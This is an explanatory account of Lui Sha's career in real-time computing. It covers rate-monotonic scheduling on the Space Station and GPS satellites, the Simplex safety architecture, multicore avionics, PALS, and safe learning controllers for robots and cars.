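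The case for fixed priorities rested partly on how they handle overload. According to the SEI project's 1988 plan, quoted by Fowler and Levine, tasks in a temporary overload would miss deadlines "in a predefined order of mission criticality". With fixed priorities and no shared locks, a task that runs too long can delay only itself and lower-priority tasks, whereas under earliest-deadline-first it may delay any task. But rate-monotonic scheduling assigns priorities by frequency rather than importance, so a vital task with a long period could be the first to miss its deadline. The designer can avoid this by splitting the task into shorter pieces that run more often, though this gives up some of the simplicity that made fixed priorities attractive.

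The loss of capacity is also often smaller than the 1973 bound implies. Obenza points out that the limit rises to 100% when the periods are harmonic, meaning each is a multiple of all the shorter ones. The control computer's periods of 20, 40 and 80 milliseconds are harmonic.

### Space Station software

In 1990 NASA adopted rate-monotonic analysis for the data management system of Space Station Freedom, a planned station later redesigned as the International Space Station. McDonnell Douglas, the prime contractor, and subcontractors including IBM and Honeywell agreed to use the method as their basic approach to real-time software.

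The station's software also had to handle events that arrive irregularly. Brinkley Sprunt, Sha and Lehoczky had published a method for this, the sporadic server, in 1989. It is a high-priority task with a budget of processor time that it can use whenever an event arrives. It regains only the time it used, one period after it began using it. For example, a server with a budget of 5 milliseconds and a period of 50 might start on an event at time 12 and use 3 milliseconds. It could use the other 2 at any time, and would regain the 3 at time 62. An event no longer has to wait for the next regular check, and the engineer can still treat the server as an ordinary periodic task in the calculation.

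Budget cuts in 1991 reduced NASA's planned use of the method. According to Fowler and Levine, the SEI team then persuaded operating-system and compiler vendors to support the sporadic server at their own expense. NASA and its main contractors agreed to use it, and NASA later decided to apply rate-monotonic analysis to all station software where suitable. Moone quotes NASA official Aaron Cohen as saying in 1992 that Freedom's computers would now be able to "budget their time".

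There is less evidence for the station that NASA built. The Cyber-Physical Systems Integration Lab quotes a 2001 message in which David Pruett, who managed the station's command and data handling software, recalled Sha's efforts "in convincing IBM on RMS principles". The message supports Sha's role in persuading the contractor but does not describe how the finished software schedules its tasks. The University of Illinois makes a stronger claim, that Sha's work "enabled the development" of the station's real-time computing system.

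### GPS satellites

Two engineers from outside the SEI, Larry Doyle and Jon Elzey of ITT, described in detail their navigation software for a new group of GPS satellites. Their account appeared in the same 1994 workshop proceedings as the panel on adoption. Their team started in 1987 and completed final qualification testing in the fall of 1993.

One processor ran 51 Ada tasks with deadlines from a few milliseconds to several minutes. It served 27 interfaces, some of which could interrupt it a thousand times a second. If the software missed a deadline, the hardware often went into an undefined or undesirable state.

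At first the engineers used a single utilization limit to give each task a time budget. But some tasks had deadlines well before the end of their periods, and some events came in bursts, so the design would have failed a test that assumed the worst case for all of them. So the engineers divided the tasks by speed into two groups, later three, and checked each group against its own limit. For tasks that could interrupt the group repeatedly, they used average rates instead of burst rates.

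Doyle and Elzey rejected the more exact response-time tests because these needed too much data about a design that kept changing. Tasks often exceeded their time budgets at every stage, and a quick overall calculation helped the team decide which code to speed up. Once the software was finished, they used a hardware analyzer to record every switch between tasks and get accurate execution times. The recordings also revealed some design flaws.

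They judged that building the system without preemptive scheduling would have been "very difficult, perhaps impossible". They were assessing their own work, and none of the satellites had flown yet, but they had no obvious reason to promote the SEI's method.

### The claim about civil aircraft

Moone wrote in the university's 2016 announcement that GRMS had been the only real-time computing method approved for safety-critical use in civil aviation since the 1990s. This is wrong if taken literally, because aviation authorities certify aircraft and their equipment, not scheduling theories. DO-178B, the guidance on airborne software that they recognized from the early 1990s, mentions both rigid time sequences and preemptive scheduling as arrangements a design may use.

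ARINC 653, a standard for running several avionics programs on one computer, also combines the two approaches. It gives each program fixed time slots in a repeating timetable and schedules the tasks inside each program by priority. Engineers can use GRMS to check the tasks inside a slot, but the timetable is closer to the older cyclic executive. A more defensible claim is that GRMS is an established way to show that tasks with fixed priorities will meet their deadlines.

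### Honors

The first major recognition came in 1992 from the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Its report *Computing the Future* included real-time computing work Sha had led among its selected accomplishments, according to his University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign biography.

The IEEE made Sha a Fellow in 1998, crediting him with helping to change real-time computing "from ad hoc process to an engineering process based on analytical methods". He chaired the IEEE's technical committee on real-time systems in 1999 and 2000. In December 2001 the committee gave him its award for outstanding technical contributions and leadership, according to his University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign curriculum vitae. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) named him a Fellow for 2005 for "contributions to real-time systems" (Kubetz, 2006, *Two Illinois engineering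 professors named as ACM Fellows*).

The 2016 Simon Ramo Medal was the highest of these honors and the clearest recognition of the work as a joint achievement. IEEE (2016) awarded it to Lehoczky, Rajkumar and Sha for contributions to "fundamental theory, practice, and standardization", and noted that they had built on Liu and Layland's work. *The Honor Roll* (2016), in Carnegie Mellon's newspaper The Piper, listed uses of the work on submarines, military jets and GPS satellites.

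In 2020 the IEEE real-time committee gave a Test-of-Time Award to the three men's 1990 paper on priority inheritance. It was one of four papers to receive the award that year, according to the Cyber-Physical Systems Integration Lab's announcement, *IEEE Technical Committee on Real-Time Systems Test of Time and Influential Paper*.

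## What did Sha do at Illinois?

At Illinois, Sha worked on ensuring that control programs issue the right commands, a harder problem than using scheduling theory to show that they issue them on time. He worked especially on how to run software safely when nobody can verify it completely. He built on the Simplex architecture, which he had started at the SEI with Rajkumar and Michael Gagliardi. They published it in 1994, and a follow-up paper won a best-paper award at an industrial process control conference in 1995, according to his Illinois CV.

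### The Simplex architecture

Simplex began as a way to try out new control software on a working machine. A new controller may perform better than the old one, but testing cannot cover every situation, and one bad command could wreck the equipment.

Simplex therefore uses two controllers. The complex one performs better, but nobody has fully verified it. Engineers have proved that the simple one can bring the machine back to safety from a known region of states, where a state is a list of measurements such as position and speed. A monitor lets the complex controller run the machine until the state nears the edge of that region, and then the simple controller takes over. The complex controller can resume once the machine is well inside the region again.

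In an invented example, the state consists of a position x and a speed v, and the simple controller can recover whenever x² + 4v² is at most 1. The monitor switches to the simple controller when this sum reaches 0.65. At x = 0.6 and v = 0.2, the sum is 0.52, so the complex controller keeps running. If the speed rises to 0.3, the sum is 0.72 and the simple controller takes over. The monitor must switch before the sum reaches 1 because the machine keeps moving between checks.

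Finding the region is the hard part. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain that designers of simple machines can calculate an ellipse-like region that is certain to lie inside the true one. For their rover, whose hazards were hard to put into equations, they instead set limits on speed and distance to obstacles.

Sha's best-known account of the idea is *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, published in *IEEE Software* in 2001. In it he questioned the common belief that diversity makes software robust. Diversity here means that several teams write the same program independently and the computer takes a majority vote. Sha objected that budgets are finite, so each team gets only part of the money and time. He modeled a program's reliability as e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent on it.

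If C/E is 0.1, a single version built with the whole budget has a reliability of 90.5%. Three versions built with a third of the budget each have a reliability of 74.1%, and a majority of them is right 83.3% of the time. A backup program with a tenth of the complexity would reach 97.0% on the same third of the budget. If C/E is 0.01, however, majority voting is more reliable than a single version, at 99.7% compared with 99.0%. The voting figures assume that the versions fail independently, which they may not do if their designers make the same mistake.

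Simplex needs a safe fallback, which is hard to provide for some machines. A car can usually brake to a stop, but an aircraft's simple controller has to keep it flying. The monitor also needs accurate measurements of the machine's state. If a speed sensor reads too low, the complex controller may stay in control until recovery is impossible. A very cautious simple controller may be able to recover from so few states that the monitor keeps interrupting the complex one.

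### Caccamo and multicore chips

Marco Caccamo visited Illinois from Italy as a doctoral student in 2000 and 2001. He and Sha began publishing together in 2000, with Giorgio Buttazzo, on control tasks that run longer than planned. Caccamo later joined the Illinois faculty. He is now a professor at the Technical University of Munich, but the Cyber-Physical Systems Integration Lab's *People* page still lists him as faculty.

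Their work on multicore chips dealt with a gap in scheduling theory. The theory's tests require each task's longest execution time, C, and assume that it does not depend on what else is running. But the processors, or cores, on a multicore chip share memory and often a cache, a small store of recently used data, so a task that needs 6 milliseconds alone may need much longer when the other cores are busy. In 2015, the university's Information Trust Institute (ITI) reported that US and European aviation authorities did not allow avionics to use more than one core of a chip for this reason.

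Sha and Caccamo developed Single Core Equivalence with Rodolfo Pellizzoni, Heechul Yun and others, including engineers from Lockheed Martin and Rockwell Collins. The system makes each core behave like a separate, slower computer. It reserves part of the cache and memory for each core, so that one core cannot push out another's data. It also limits how often each core may use the shared memory.

Suppose the memory can guarantee 1,000 transfers per millisecond and four cores get 250 each. A core that uses up its 250 transfers early has to wait for the next millisecond, which limits how much it can slow the others. Engineers can then find C for a task under its core's allowance and use the single-core tests again. However, a core may have to wait even when the memory is free.

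ITI also reported that Sha was working with the Federal Aviation Administration's chief scientist for software certification on requirements for multicore avionics. This is evidence that he took part in the discussion, but not that the authorities adopted his method.

### PALS

Computers on a network raise a related problem, because each has its own clock and the clocks never agree exactly. Suppose an aircraft has two flight-control computers and the pilot presses a button to switch from one to the other. If one computer acts on the button slightly before the other, both may briefly be in control, or neither may.

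Designers can write extra logic to handle every order of events, but that makes the software hard to verify. A model checker is a program that explores every state a design can reach. If two computers each take three steps, those steps can occur in 20 orders, and the number grows quickly with more steps or more computers.

Sha, Al-Nayeem and colleagues (2009) offered a way to avoid this in *PALS* (Physically Asynchronous Logically Synchronous). Engineers design and verify the software as if one global clock drove all the computers, and middleware, a layer of software underneath, makes the real network behave that way. Each computer runs once per period and reads only messages from the previous period. The middleware holds back any message that would arrive too early.

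The period must be long enough for every message to arrive before the next period starts. For example, if the clocks differ by at most 1 millisecond, a computation takes up to 5 milliseconds and a message takes up to 3, the period must be at least 9 milliseconds. The exact order of events within a period then doesn't matter, so the model checker doesn't have to check every order.

The avionics company Rockwell Collins tested PALS on a flight-control system with two redundant computers. Moone reported that Steve Miller of the company showed that model checking time fell from over 35 hours to less than 30 seconds. This speedup of more than 4,000 times comes from one laboratory design, and a system with fewer possible orders of events would gain less. PALS also adds its own middleware, and Nam, Sha and colleagues (2014) noted in *Applying software model checking to PALS systems* that this code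 still needed checking, although the protocol had a formal proof.

The work won the David Lubkowski award for digital avionics from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Sha's curriculum vitae lists him as a co-recipient in 2009. The Cyber-Physical Systems Integration Lab's news list dates the award to 2021, but that must be a mistake, because Moone had already mentioned it in 2016.

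### Medical guidance

Sha also applied formal models to emergency medicine. His team worked with the physician Richard Berlin and intensive-care doctors at Carle Hospital in Illinois to turn written treatment guidelines into programs that track a patient's condition and guide staff through the recommended steps. Six Carle physicians evaluated a system for cardiac arrest and unanimously recommended a clinical trial, according to ITI. According to Sha's curriculum vitae, the cardiac arrest system was in a second phase of clinical evaluation by April 2020, and a system for sepsis in children was due to enter its first phase at another Illinois hospital that year.

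He argues there that the need is growing, because estimates of annual US deaths from preventable medical errors rose from between 44,000 and 98,000 in 1999 to more than 400,000 in 2013. But the estimates come from different studies, so they do not show that errors increased.

### Advice to government

Sha served on a team that advised the Office of the Secretary of Defense on avionics, including software problems in the F-22 fighter during its development. In a 2003 letter to the university, his former colleague van Tilborg, then at the Defense Department, credited him with helping to raise software stability "by an order of magnitude" on the F-22 program's lead jets. The passage quoted in Sha's university curriculum vitae includes no failure counts or description of what he changed. In 2004 the head of the F-35 program thanked him for helping to assess that aircraft's avionics.

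From 2005 to 2007 Sha was a member of a National Academies committee on dependable software. He writes that the principle behind Simplex is a key component of the committee's report. The passage his laboratory quotes from the report strongly recommends simplicity ("There is no alternative to simplicity"), but it is about keeping critical functions and their interactions simple and does not mention a backup controller.

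NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, appointed Sha to the Aeronautics Committee of the NASA Advisory Council for 2015 to 2017. Sha told ITI that NASA wanted universities to have more say in choosing research questions, instead of only answering its calls for proposals. He also reviewed the safety-critical systems branch of NASA's Langley Research Center in 2013 and 2017, and helped plan the National Science Foundation's program on cyber-physical systems.

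### Controllers that learn

A neural network is an extreme case of software that nobody can fully verify. Sha's University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign biography contrasts it with a physics model, a small, validated model of cause and effect whose properties, such as stability, engineers can prove. A deep neural network is a much larger model of correlations. It may capture real effects that the physics model omits, but it may also pick up spurious correlations from its training data and give outputs that contradict physical laws. Sha's remedy is to use physics models to "edit" the network.

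*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) put this into practice. Sha and Caccamo were co-authors, and the first author, Hongpeng Cao, was a doctoral researcher in Munich. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Such programs usually train in a simulator, which never matches the real machine exactly. Continuing to learn on the real machine would close the gap, but mistakes there can cause damage.

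The design has three parts:

- The student is the learning controller. It adds a learned correction to a command from a fixed physics-based formula.
- The teacher is a controller based on a more detailed physics model, and its only job is safety.
- The coordinator decides which of them controls the machine.

The coordinator computes sᵀPs, where s is the state and P is a matrix that defines the safe region. This value is 1 at the edge of the region. On a four-legged robot, the teacher took over when the value reached 0.65 and steered the robot back toward safety for at least 10 control steps. The system also replaced unsafe actions in the student's training data with ones based on the teacher's actions, so the student learned from each takeover.

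The student had trained in a simulator to walk at 0.6 meters per second, but the real robot had to walk at 0.35. Without the teacher, the student broke the safety limits, even after 20 practice runs of 15 seconds each on the real robot. With the teacher, the robot stayed within the limits in the first run and in the later runs that Cao and colleagues show. When they switched the teacher off in the twentieth run, the student still walked safely, though 20 runs amount to only five minutes of practice. Cao and colleagues promise "lifetime safety" whether or not the student succeeds, but their proof assumes a limit on how wrong the teacher's physics model can be.

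Other groups, working without Sha, have adapted Simplex to neural networks. Nesti and colleagues in Pisa, including Sha's former co-author Buttazzo, run the network and the safety software in isolated parts of one computer. Their backup can take over when the network's output is wrong or arrives too late.

Abrupt switching can itself get in the way of learning. Whenever the backup takes over, the machine does the same thing whatever the student proposed, so the student cannot tell which of its proposals was better. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, again with Sha and Caccamo, therefore blend the two commands:

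command = (1 − λ) × learned command + λ × safe command.

The weight λ is 0 well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at its edge. The program also learns how sharply λ should rise. A blend of a safe command and an unsafe one is not necessarily safe, so the method, called AutoSafe, still gives the backup full control at the edge. Cao, Zhao and colleagues compared it with ordinary Simplex switching on four simulated tasks, with these averages over five runs:

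| Task | Score, switching | Violations, switching | Score, AutoSafe | Violations, AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 384.5 | 0 | 477.7 | 0 |
| Regulating blood glucose | −124.0 | 0 | −131.2 | 0 |
| Flying a quadrotor | 17.5 | 50.0 | 740.8 | 0 |
| Steering a four-legged robot | 1,880.5 | 0.2 | 2,015.2 | 0 |

Higher scores are better. AutoSafe's clearest gain was on the quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. Switching scored slightly higher on the glucose task, and scores for the four-legged robot varied too much between runs to show which method was better. AutoSafe also learned safely on a real cart and pole in three runs. Designing its backup still requires a model of the machine, and a poor model can limit what the program learns.

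In these experiments the controller is given the state of the machine. A self-driving car has to work out much of it from cameras and laser scans, often with a neural network that may miss an obstacle. Perception Simplex, an earlier design from Sha's group, adds a conventional laser-based detector. The group calculated how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for the detector to be certain to find it, and used this to set a speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the network misses an obstacle that the detector finds, the car brakes to a stop.

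This is safe but often unnecessary, because the detector cannot tell whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), with Sha as last author, lets the safety software use the network's lane markings. Safety standards normally forbid it to rely on such unverified information. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car that misreads its lane is in danger anyway, so the exception does not weaken the original guarantee, which covers only missed obstacles.

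They tested this in a driving simulator by making the network fail to detect a stationary obstacle, with ten runs for each design. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed every time with the network alone and stopped every time with either safety design. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car never crashed, but it finished its route in only one of ten runs with Perception Simplex, compared with seven with the new design.

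The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either standing still or moving away from the car. Bansal and colleagues show that the new design can be riskier than Perception Simplex if the network gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong. A single disturbance could plausibly cause both errors, because both outputs come from the same sensor data.
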